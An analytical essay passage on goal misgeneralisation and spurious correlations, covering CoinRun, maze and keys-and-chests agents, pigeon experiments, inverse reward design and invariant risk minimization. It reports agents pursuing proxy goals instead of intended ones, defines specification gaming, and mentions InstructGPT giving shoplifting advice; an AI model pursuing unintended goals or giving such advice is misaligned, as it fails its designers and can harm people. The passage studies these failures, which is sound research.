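The agents' preferences were surprisingly consistent, although nothing in training had rewarded consistency. A model that gave each object a single score for each agent correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Overall, shape influenced the agents more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature, and black the weakest.

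Earlier training also continued to influence the agents' choices. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' weights, and training raises the weights of the rewarded object's features until its value reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a weight of 1 each. If training then switches to a red diamond, that object already has a value of 1 because it is red. The missing 1 is split equally between its two features, so red rises to 1.5 and diamond to 0.5, while cross stays at 1. Given a choice between a blue cross and a blue diamond, this agent would favour the cross, even though its most recent rewards all came from diamonds. If the training order were reversed, it would favour the diamond.

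The real agents showed each of these effects. Features from the first stage kept their influence, a feature common to both stages grew stronger, and the new feature gained less than it would have on its own. But the order of training seems to account for only a small part of the variation, since a version of the model that left it out predicted the results almost as well. Each agent also had only one random seed, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much chance contributes.

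In an older maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested them with a yellow gem and a red line. Leaving aside mazes where the line blocked the way to the gem, the agents chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so they mostly followed colour rather than shape. On a quick reading, the two studies support opposite rules about what agents follow.

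*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that either rule is too simple. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that shrinking the original pictures to the agent's resolution erased lines about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects in pure colours, simplified the mazes and trained 100 agents that differed only in the seed. Each agent then played 1,000 test levels.

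Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as before, though several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Someone who saw only the test with the green line might have concluded that many of these agents had learned to follow shape.

The likely explanation is how computers store colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. A network can therefore find a yellow line using the red grid alone, the green grid alone, or both. A network that relies on the green grid responds to a green line much as it does to the yellow line from training, but barely detects a red line. The reverse is true for a network that relies on the red grid. Chance seems to determine which grid a network relies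 on.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this explanation with 100 new agents in mazes with plain black backgrounds. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. If the explanation is right, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. They did, but the first preference accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in the second, so something else also influenced the second preference.

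Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A researcher who had trained ten agents, or even a hundred, would probably have missed this behaviour.

### One goal or several

A maze experiment casts doubt on the assumption, made so far, that an agent follows only one feature. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with cheese always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agents ignored it and went to the corner. The team then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually widened that region. Agents became more likely to find cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a substitute for the cheese until the region was quite large.

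*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines 15 of these networks, one of them closely. Each was trained with the cheese in a square region of a different size, from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15. The networks trained with the two smallest regions did not go after cheese outside the top-right area. The network studied closely was trained with a 5 by 5 region. Going to the corner would bring it near the cheese but often not onto it, so it could get more reward in training by responding to the cheese itself.

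The team tested this network in about 5,000 mazes where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner separated at some point, and it reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A statistical model that used only three distances predicted the agent's choice correctly 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the point where the routes separated, or far from that point in a straight line. The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because the agent has to walk around the walls and this distance has no bearing on its reward. Mini and colleagues are less sure of this effect than of the effect of the number of steps.

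They also looked inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 channels in one middle layer, each a small grid of numbers, appeared to track where the cheese was. The team replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers recorded in another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's most likely move at the point of separation changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent. Raising a single one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often drew the agent towards the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect, so other parts of the network probably track it too.

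Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context. The behaviour alone could also fit a single goal, such as reaching cheese when it is close and the corner otherwise, since almost any pattern of choices can be described as one complicated goal. The channel experiments are better evidence for several goals. They changed how strongly the cheese attracted the agent without retraining the network, and the agent still tended to head for the corner. This suggests that the two behaviours rely on at least partly separate mechanisms, in which case the question of whether the agent learned to seek the cheese or the corner has no single answer.

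An agent may also pursue something that is useful only as a means. In the keys-and-chests game, which Langosco and colleagues adapted from an existing maze game, opening a chest earns a reward and uses up one key, but collecting a key earns nothing. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The test levels reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless. Agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes they got stuck trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

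Keys and chests are not perfectly confounded, because the agent is rewarded for opening chests and never for picking up keys. But an agent that pursues keys for their own sake loses little reward in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who built their own version of the environment, treat most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests as only approximately non-distinguishing. In these levels, a key-seeking agent collects keys somewhat too early but still opens chests. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours for keys it can't use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys attracted the agents partly because keys come up more often than rewards, which gives agents more chances to learn to pursue keys.

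### Pigeons trained on a compound

Psychologists found the same problem in animals long before CoinRun. In *Attention in the Pigeon* (1961), George Reynolds gave two pigeons food for pecking at a white triangle on a red background, but not for pecking at a white circle on a green background. The triangle and the red background always appeared together, so a pigeon could use either one to tell when pecking would bring food. When Reynolds then showed the shapes and colours separately, one bird pecked mainly at the triangle and the other mainly at the red background.

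Like the maze agents trained from different seeds, the two birds received identical rewards but came to rely on different features, and their behaviour during training did not show the difference. However, two birds are too few to estimate how common each outcome is, and they differed in their genes and earlier experience. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could hold everything fixed except the seed and repeat the training a hundred times.

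Pigeons do not always settle on one feature either. In *Multiple Feature Use in Pigeons' Category Discrimination*, Lea, Pothos and colleagues (2018) review studies from Reynolds onwards and find that some birds rely on a single feature when one is enough. But in their own first experiment, circles differed in colour and size, either of which was sufficient, and all the pigeons used both. Their second experiment used striped discs that differed in colour, stripe angle and stripe width, with the differences adjusted so that the birds learned about all three features at roughly the same rate. All three influenced the birds' choices, and none dominated consistently from bird to bird. Lea and colleagues conclude that salience, how strongly a difference stands out to the animal, helps to determine whether one feature or several control its behaviour. Coding the coin as 2 has a similar effect in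 the two-weight learner.

Learners don't always concentrate on a feature, even when it is perfectly reliable. *Focused and distributed* (Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with pigeons in which one feature of a picture always indicated its category and six others did so only some of the time. The pigeons spread their attention over several features instead of concentrating on the reliable one. Reliability is different from salience, both for these pigeons and for the maze agents that kept using the corner after it no longer precisely indicated where the cheese was.

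Nobody describes either of Reynolds's birds as having learned the wrong thing, because he gave food for responding to a compound stimulus and didn't care which half of it a bird used.

### From the agent's preference to the task

If agents trained on two confounded features usually follow one of them, that feature may seem to be the task. On this view, the task in CoinRun was to reach the end of the level, so the agents learned it correctly and the researchers misidentified it.

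The variation between seeds is a serious problem for the view that an agent's preference fixes its task. All 100 of the first maze agents trained with the same reward function and the same kind of maze, so on this view, changing only the random seed would have changed the task. A defender could reply that each agent has its own task, but then "the task" is just another name for what the agent does, and no competent agent could pursue the wrong goal.

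What most agents do depends on details unrelated to reward, so it seems a poor way for the defender to settle what the task was. It would give a clear answer in CoinRun, where all ten agents ran to the end. But an engineer who stored the maze images in a different colour format could change which lines the agents mistake for the yellow one, without changing the reward code. What most agents do may also depend on what they learned first, as Brown and Young's results suggest. It is hard to see why a colour format or earlier training should decide what later training was for.

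Even if every possible learner agreed, their preference would not help determine whether the code rewards the coin or the end. As the earlier comparison of $R_{\rm coin}$ and $R_{\rm end}$ showed, the same program with the same seed produces the same network under either function. If 90 out of 100 seeds produce agents that run to the end when the code rewards the coin, the same 90 will do so when the code rewards the end. The preference is equally probable under both hypotheses, so observing it does not change their relative odds.

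The preference is still worth measuring because it lets an engineer predict what an agent will do in a new level. It can also be evidence about the task if someone acted on it. Suppose an engineer tried several network designs, watched the resulting agents in levels with displaced coins, and kept the design whose agents ran to the end. An outsider could reasonably infer that the engineer wanted an agent that runs to the end. That inference relies on the engineer's choice, so it would fail if the engineer had picked the design without knowing how its agents behaved.

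## The designer's intent as the test

The rewards and the network's bias leave open whether the task was to reach the coin or the end of the level, but the designer of the training may have intended one of them. According to the intent criterion, a feature is incidental if the designer would not want the agent to pursue it when the feature and the goal are separated. The word "goal" might seem to assume the answer, so it is safer to apply the criterion to a particular level. If the coin were halfway along, the designer might want the agent to go to the coin, which would make the end of the level incidental, or to run on to the end, which would make the coin incidental.

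The criterion is what the designer wants the agent to pursue, which can differ from what she wrote in the reward code. Pursuing a feature is also different from using it. A designer who wants the agent to collect coins may be happy for it to start every level by running right, since the coins are usually there.

### What "intended" means in existing definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a model as misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. One of its examples is the CoinRun experiment, which it describes as researchers training an agent to collect a coin. That description already includes the researchers' intention. An engineer who wanted an agent that runs to the end could have used the same training levels and rewards, and we would then say she had trained it to reach the end.

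Shah and colleagues also rely on an intended goal, which they list for each of their examples. In a game where the agent earns reward by chopping trees, the intended goal is to chop sustainably, because trees grow back very slowly once few are left. Early in training, the agent was so bad at chopping that getting faster was always an improvement. Chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible therefore meant doing the same thing until the agent became good enough to cut down all the trees in most of its environments.

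Their paper distinguishes three kinds of objective. The ideal objective is the good behaviour that the designers have in mind. The design objective is their attempt to formalise it, which in CoinRun is the reward function. The revealed objective is whatever best describes what the system does. A gap between the ideal and design objectives is specification gaming, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives is goal misgeneralisation. The formal definition takes the intended goal from the scoring function used in training, so "intended" there refers to the design objective.

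The difference between the ideal objective (what the designer wants) and the design objective (what the code rewards) matters little in CoinRun, because the designers' description and their code both make the coin the goal. It matters for the finishing tape, where the designer wants the character to cross the line but the code rewards breaking the tape. Suppose that in a level with the tape halfway along, an agent passes under it and crosses the line. The agent has misgeneralised according to the design objective, even though it has done exactly what the designer wanted. The intent criterion uses the ideal objective, so someone applying it can't rely on the code alone.

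### The written reward as evidence of intent

The code is still evidence of what the designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes weighing that evidence by treating a reward function, written with certain environments in mind, as an observation about the designer's wishes rather than as the definition of the task.

In one example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. Once in use, the robot comes across lava. Alice never thought about lava, and her function gives it an arbitrary value. A robot that optimised the function as written might drive straight through the lava.

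The method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Each path $\xi$ has a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and a reward function is a list of weights on those features. If $w^*$ stands for the weights that reflect what Alice really wants, $\tilde{w}$ for the weights she writes down and $\tilde{M}$ for the training environment, then

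$$P(\tilde{w}\mid w^*,\tilde{M})\propto\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid\xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde{w},\tilde{M})\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is how Alice expects the robot to behave in training if she gives it the weights $\tilde{w}$. The expression in square brackets is the value of that behaviour by her true standards. The number $\beta$ represents how good she is at designing rewards, and if it were zero she would choose at random. Applying Bayes's theorem to this formula gives the probability of each possible $w^*$, given the weights she wrote.

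Suppose a typical training path crosses ten dirt cells worth $-0.5$ each and reaches a target worth 10. The path crosses no lava, so the true weight on lava is multiplied by zero, and the path's true value is $10-5=5$ whether Alice would hate lava, love it or not care. What she wrote is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot's uncertainty about it does not change.

Now the robot must choose between a short route with three dirt cells and one lava cell, and a detour with eight dirt cells. If the written weight on lava happens to be zero, the short route scores 8.5 and the detour 6, so a literal robot takes the short route. A cautious robot considers lava weights from −20 to +20 and compares the worst cases. The short route could score as little as −11.5, while the detour scores 6 whatever the weight on lava, so the cautious robot takes the detour. If the unfamiliar terrain were really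 worth +20, that robot would score 6 when it could have scored 28.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, and they expect that the key to doing better is for the robot to ask the designer questions.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on small grid maps with no lava in training and 5 per cent lava in the test. Robots using the method entered the lava less often than robots that took the stated reward literally. The method also worked when the robot had only raw terrain measurements and no label for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on the output of a classifier trained to recognise only dirt, grass and targets. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target, which misled the literal robot. The robot using inverse reward design had a harder inference to make, because it had to find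 a reward based on the raw measurements that would match behaviour planned from the classifier's output.

Another experiment in "Inverse Reward Design" is closer to CoinRun. The robot had two sensors that always agreed about the terrain in training. In the test, some cells looked like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other. A robot that took the written reward literally went to these cells if that reward relied on the sensor that read them as targets. The robot using inverse reward design treated the intended reward as equally likely to depend on either sensor, and it went to a target on which both agreed.

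### Applying the method to the coin

Suppose the CoinRun designer values touching the coin at $a$ and reaching the end at $b$, and the trained agent succeeds in a share $p$ of the ordinary levels. The agent does both whenever it succeeds, so the true value of its behaviour is $p(a+b)$. The earlier comparison of the two reward functions showed that rewarding the coin and rewarding the end would produce the same agent, and so the same $p$. A designer who thought only about behaviour in training would therefore be equally likely to write either function, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. Her choice to reward the coin would then be no evidence that she cared about it.

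This surprising result depends on the assumption that designers choose a reward function only for the behaviour it produces in training. Real designers also tend to write down what they mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Similarly, a designer who wanted the character to reach the end of the level would probably have rewarded reaching the end.

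The strength of this inference depends on what else the designer could have written. In CoinRun, checking the character's position is about as easy as checking whether it has touched a coin. Suppose that 95 per cent of designers who want the coin would reward the coin, and that 20 per cent of those who want the end of the level would too. Someone who began with even odds should then be about 83 per cent confident that the designer wanted the coin. With the finishing tape, the sensor is the convenient choice even for a designer who cares only about the line. If 80 per cent of such designers would use it, the same calculation gives only 54 per cent confidence that the designer cares about the tape. In an extreme case, what the designer wants may not be among her options. The follow-up paper *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows for this by not requiring the true reward function to be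 among those the designer can choose from.

### When the designer never considered the case

CoinRun's designers had no levels with displaced coins, so they may have had no intention about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a much more general form of this worry, which Saul Kripke developed in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

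$$x\ \text{quus}\ y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

All her past sums fit both functions. If she meant quus, 5 is the answer that accords with her past use of the word. The sceptic lets her remember everything she has done and thought, and asks which part of it makes it true that she meant plus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that a satisfactory answer must identify a fact that constitutes her having meant plus, and that this fact must determine how she ought to answer in new cases.

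A sceptic about CoinRun could suggest that by "collect the coin" the designers meant "collect the coin if it lies at the end of the level, and otherwise run to the end". Everything they had previously written and done fits this reading. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models and concludes that learning from past use can explain why a model uses an expression correctly in familiar contexts, but does not by itself justify keeping the same meaning in very different ones. The intent criterion relies on the designer's intent to settle what the agent's training leaves open, but the sceptic can reply that the designer's past words and actions are also finite and fit both readings.

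An obvious answer is that the designer's intention is what she would say if someone asked her. This is a version of dispositionalism, which explains meaning by how a person is disposed to respond. Kripke objects that people's dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too large for any human brain to add. That difficulty hardly arises for CoinRun, since anyone can draw a level with the coin in the middle and show it to her. His second objection, that she might answer wrongly because she is tired or has misunderstood the picture, is more serious here. To discount such an answer, we need some idea of what she wanted apart from her answers, but her answers were supposed to tell us what she wanted. Kripke also argues that a disposition indicates only what she will say, whereas an intention determines what she should say if she is to stick to it.

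David Lewis replied to the sceptic that quaddition means doing something different when the numbers get big, and that nothing in the person amounts to an intention to do that, so she intends addition. This is also a good reply to the strange reading of "collect the coin", which changes the instruction partway. But it doesn't help us choose between "collect the coin" and "reach the end", because each of those instructions stays the same in every level.

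Crispin Wright's account is more useful. He holds that a person's best judgment about what she intends determines what she intends. If the designer looks carefully at a level with a displaced coin and concludes that she wanted the agent to go to the coin, then she did want that. Intentions routinely cover cases that nobody has thought about, even if a critic might object that the designer's judgment creates her intention instead of reporting it. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's meetings with friends, nearly always in restaurants. Nobody had considered a pandemic, but she wanted to meet people where she preferred, and during a pandemic that meant video calls.

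Kripke's argument also gives no special reason to distrust designers' intentions, because it applies to all language. If no fact determines what the designer meant by "coin", then no fact determines what anyone means by "the end of the level" or any other expression, a conclusion Kripke himself called intolerable.

A designer's purposes may also not cover the new case. Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels, and for that purpose an agent that ran to the end was as useful as one that sought the coin. They also modelled the game on platform games like Sonic, in which a player finishes a level by reaching its end. But they state that the character's goal is to collect the coin, and this is the best evidence of what they would have wanted in a level with the coin halfway along.

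### When designers disagree

OpenAI intended InstructGPT, an early language model that learned from human ratings, to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Yet it gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen few harmful questions in training. If so, "give an informative answer" would have fitted the ratings as well as "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful".

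Shah and colleagues do not settle on this explanation, because the raters were told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred the harmful answer. One of the model's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed. If so, part of the training process rewarded the advice and part penalised it, and they consider it unclear whether this was goal misgeneralisation.

The best reply is to make the verdict relative to a person or group. A feature can be incidental for the company that commissioned a model but part of the task for a rater. Often one party has the authority to decide, as when an employer gives raters written instructions, and the criterion can then be based on that party's intention. The drawback is that "the agent learned the wrong goal" is incomplete unless it specifies whose intention defines the right goal. If two designers with equal authority want different things in a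 level with a displaced coin, the criterion can't be used to classify the feature there, though the designers may still agree about most other levels.

### Intentions stated after the failure

A designer who watches an agent run past a coin may say that the coin was the goal all along, but she might be inventing that intention to explain why the result looks wrong. Bell and Wang (2026) give some reason to suspect this in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. They observe that researchers typically investigate spurious correlations only after a test has exposed a failure, so researchers often apply the label when a result has already disappointed them.

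There is a fairly good answer to this charge in the case of CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues named collecting the coin as the goal, and made it the only source of reward, before the experiments with displaced coins, so they had no failure to explain away.

The yellow line that Langosco and colleagues used in one of their mazes has no such history. If its designers had announced after the test that they had wanted lines rather than yellow things, nobody could have checked. They avoided this problem by making their diagnosis conditional on what the designer meant. A designer can also protect herself by writing down, before training, what the agent should do in a few levels where the obvious candidate goals call for different behavior. That record would also help to distinguish an invented intention from a change of mind. If she sees agents run to the end of the level and decides she likes that,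 she has a new goal for the next agent, but the agent she already has still failed by the old one.

### Judgments of relevance

Many researchers apply something like the intent criterion without mentioning anyone's intentions. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and related problems to see how researchers explained what was wrong with the correlations. Only 12 papers (4 per cent) used a causal definition, the standard one in statistics. In 104 papers (36 per cent), the complaint was that the correlation was irrelevant to the task, and in 126 (44 per cent), that it would not hold in new data. Other reasons included possible harm and how a human would do the task, and many papers gave more than one reason.

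Bell and Wang argue that calling a feature irrelevant reflects what the researcher wants the model to do, rather than a property of the data. They discuss a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, in which a person poses with a freshly caught fish. The label is "tench", a kind of fish, so researchers would count only the fish as relevant. The available labels include "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person". If the label had been "angler", the person in the same photograph would have been relevant too. In a popular test set of water birds and land birds, the background likewise counts as irrelevant, although water is a reasonable clue to a water bird.

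These counts come from the wording of papers that Bell and Wang found mainly through keyword searches, so they show how researchers justify their judgments in print, not necessarily how they reach them. They also show that researchers use criteria other than intent, since the most common complaint concerned new data. Someone has to choose which new data to consider, but Bell and Wang found that researchers who made this complaint rarely specified which data they meant.

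### Supplying intent when the data cannot

If a designer's levels never separate the coin from the end, she has to convey her intention by some means other than the rewards. She could describe the task in words. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite Starace (2023), who investigated whether plain-language descriptions can shift an agent's bias towards the intended goal. She could also let the agent call on an expert in unfamiliar situations, with a penalty for doing so, as Trinh and colleagues did.

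Telling a model the intended task does not always work. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of evaluating expressions such as $x+y-3$, asking the user for any unknown values. Each example had exactly two unknowns, so the rule "ask at least one question, then answer" fitted them all. They also instructed the model to give the value once it knew all the variables. Yet when asked to evaluate $6+2$, it asked what 6 was.

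A more direct method is to stop the learner from using the unwanted feature. The earlier learner's weights for the coin and the end only had to add up to 1. If an engineer holds the weight for the end at zero, the weight for the coin must be 1. The learner then predicts full reward for a coin alone and none for the end alone, even though the training levels and rewards have not changed. If she held the coin's weight at zero instead, these predictions would be reversed.

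Concept ablation fine-tuning applies this idea to large language models. A person selects patterns in the network's internal activity that correspond to an unwanted concept, and the training program removes those patterns while the network learns. The person's choice provides information about the designer's intent that is missing from the training data. The person must also identify every important unwanted concept that the network could learn instead. If an engineer had blocked only the concept of the end wall in CoinRun, the agent could still have learned to "move right", which is what it seems to have learned anyway.

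### Verdicts on the four test cases

By this criterion, the end of the level in CoinRun is incidental to the task. This verdict is based on what the designers wrote about the game, and it would change if better evidence showed that they wanted the character to finish the level whether or not it collected the coin.

By this criterion, the finishing tape is instead incidental, even though it triggers the reward just as the coin does. The designer would want the character to cross the line even if the tape were halfway along the level.

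The agent relies on gravity but does not pursue it, so gravity is not a rival goal. The criterion as stated also does not count gravity as incidental. If gravity were halved and the agent overshot the platforms, it would still be pursuing what the designer wants.

The designer would not want the agent to go to the lamp when the coin is somewhere else, so the lamp is not part of the goal. She may not mind if the agent uses the lamp to find the coin, as long as it still goes to the coin when the two are apart. To check that it does, she would need to test it on a level where the lamp has been moved away from the coin.

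## The deployment distribution as the test

A company that licenses a trained agent wants to know whether it will work in the levels its customers play, and may not know or care what its designer intended. The deployment criterion is based on this question, so a correlation is spurious if it holds in training but fails in deployment. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) defines spurious correlations in almost these words. Brown and Young draw the same contrast when they describe goal misgeneralisation.

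### A difference between two distributions

In CoinRun, the correlation in question is between arriving at the end of the level and receiving reward. It is spurious, according to this criterion, if

$$P_{\rm train}(\text{reward}\mid\text{arrival at the end})=1\quad\text{and}\quad P_{\rm deploy}(\text{reward}\mid\text{arrival at the end})<1$$

where the subscripts indicate whether the levels come from the training distribution or the deployment distribution.

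Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the change between training and deployment by how much return an agent could lose if it pursued the substitute goal. They call a level $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the substitute goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return on the true goal. These levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the training distribution and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment distribution. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is close to zero, so training has little chance to correct the agent, and $\beta$ is close to one.

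Both definitions need a standard of success in deployment as well as a set of levels. Displacing the coin separates the two features, but which one fails depends on the reward in the code. The end of the level fails if the code contains $R_{\rm coin}$, and the coin fails if it contains $R_{\rm end}$. The examples below assume $R_{\rm coin}$ unless otherwise noted.

### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a version of this criterion in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* to describe many failures of neural networks. They define a shortcut as a rule that works on new examples from the training distribution but fails on examples that differ systematically from them. The unseen CoinRun levels in Cobbe and colleagues' tests were new examples from the training distribution, the easier case, since the coin stayed at the end.

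Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to use position. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A test with shapes of random size would have exposed that rule.

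Each of these tests reveals a rule by breaking one regularity and keeping another. Another test could keep the positions and break the link with shape by drawing moons where the stars used to be and still labelling them "star". A network that relied on shape would then fail, and one that relied on position would pass. Nobody would accept this as a fair test of recognising stars, because people already expect the label to follow the shape. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that a network cannot infer it from such training data.

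They also describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint. If every later maze had used the same paints, smell would have kept working, and it would not count as spurious under the deployment criterion. The researchers objected to it because they wanted to study colour vision.

### Invariance across training environments

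Training data sometimes contain clues about which correlations will fail later. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Their method looks for correlations that vary between training environments (batches of data from different places, times or conditions). If 80 per cent of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90 per cent in another's, the background is an unstable guide to whether the animal is a cow.

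The method learns a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which makes a prediction from those features. It minimises the total error over the training environments, but only among representations for which one and the same classifier is the best choice in every environment. The following example shows how this can expose a feature:

$$Y=X_1+\text{noise of variance }\sigma^2,\qquad X_2=Y+\text{noise of variance }1$$

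The task is to predict $Y$, and $X_1$ also has variance $\sigma^2$. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$ itself, whatever $\sigma^2$ is. The best prediction from $X_2$ alone is $X_2$ multiplied by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12)$. That multiplier is about 0.95 in an environment where $\sigma^2$ is 10 and about 0.98 where it is 20. This small difference is enough to show that the relationship is unstable. In a later environment with $\sigma^2=0.5$, the right multiplier would be 0.5.

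Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label indicated whether the digit was below five, but a random quarter of the labels were wrong. Colour matched the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other and only 10 per cent in the test. Ordinary training produced a model that was 87.4 per cent accurate in training and 17.1 per cent accurate in the test. Invariant risk minimisation scored 70.8 per cent in training and 66.9 per cent in the test, not far below the 73.0 per cent test score of a model that saw only grey images.

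This success depended on the difference between 80 and 90 per cent. Suppose someone divides the ordinary CoinRun levels into three environments by difficulty. In all three, reaching the end always brings reward, and so does touching the coin. The two-weight learner described earlier predicts reward perfectly in every environment with any pair of weights that sum to 1, so every such pair satisfies the invariance condition. The main theorem in "Invariant Risk Minimization", which covers linear models, requires environments to differ enough that each new one rules out some of the remaining solutions. Adding environments cannot meet that requirement if the coin input equals the end input in all of them.

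A learner also needs to know which examples belong to which environment. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that learning the invariant features is impossible without environment labels, unless the learner has further inductive biases or information. Even a good set of environments offers limited protection against unfamiliar data. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a model that almost satisfies the practical objective of invariant risk minimization and matches the ideal invariant model on nearly all training inputs. On inputs far from the training data, the model relies on spurious correlations, as an ordinarily trained model does.

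### What running to the end costs

When the deployment distribution is known, the cost of relying on the end of the level is easy to calculate. Suppose that success is worth 10, that 30 per cent of deployment levels have a displaced coin, and that the end-runner touches such a coin by accident half the time. Leave discounting aside, and suppose that neither policy ever dies. Compared with a coin-seeker, the end-runner loses on average

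$$10\times 0.3\times(1-0.5)=1.5$$

per level. The calculation is the same as for the coin-seeker's advantage in training, except that the share of displaced coins now comes from deployment. In 100 levels, the end-runner collects 15 displaced coins on the way, which ends those episodes, and reaches the end in the other 85. It finds a coin there in 70 of them, so about 82 per cent of its arrivals bring reward.

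| Deployment levels with a displaced coin | Arrivals at the end that bring reward | End-runner's average loss per level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 per cent | 0 |
| 1 per cent | 99.5 per cent | 0.05 |
| 30 per cent | 82 per cent | 1.5 |
| 100 per cent | 0 | 5 |

If we replaced the success rate of one half in the third row with the rate Armstrong and colleagues measured for their trained agent, the loss would be about 1.2. An end-runner that always jumped over displaced coins would lose 3.

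The table does not settle how large a loss counts as failure. An agent that averages 8.5 out of 10 is doing fairly well by many standards. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues require low reward for goal misgeneralisation but do not formally define "low". A strict reading of the criterion needs no threshold, because a single failure makes the correlation spurious, but it can lead the company to choose the worse agent. Suppose the coin-seeker climbs to high platforms to look for coins and therefore dies in 2 per cent of all levels, losing an average of 0.2 per level. If 1 per cent of the coins are displaced, the end-runner loses an average of only 0.05, and the company should prefer it even though its correlation sometimes fails. The coin-seeker is the better choice only when more than about 4 per cent of the coins are displaced.

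### When the deployment changes or is unknown

Suppose one company uses the agent in levels from the original generator, and another uses it in levels built by players, who can put the coin anywhere. The two copies have identical weights, but only the second company's copy relies on a spurious cue.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray images from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on images from new ones. It had learned to recognise each hospital, for example from a metal token in the image, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. This information was useful within the original hospitals. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes a model that performed exceptionally well in its test environment by relying completely on a correlation there, but would transfer very poorly. The paper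 still calls the correlation spurious. Under a strict deployment criterion, it would not be spurious until someone used the model elsewhere.

A supporter might accept this, since people judge tools in a similar way. A summer tyre that slides on snow is unsuitable for winter but not defective. Calling an agent faulty would then be shorthand for calling it unsuitable for a particular use. The criterion also has the practical advantage of permitting harmless reliance on correlations that never break. Bell and Wang give the example of moonlight and tides. Neither causes the other, but both follow the phase of the moon, so a model that predicts the tidal range from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well for as long as anyone uses it.

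*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) rejects this approach and calls a correlation spurious if it involves a feature that is not relevant to the task, however strong the correlation is and wherever it holds. In the earlier example of water birds and land birds, the paper counts the background as spurious even though water birds do appear on water more often. According to the paper, the bird's own characteristics would be the spurious features if the task were to classify by habitat. This definition leaves open who decides what the task is, a question the deployment criterion was supposed to avoid.

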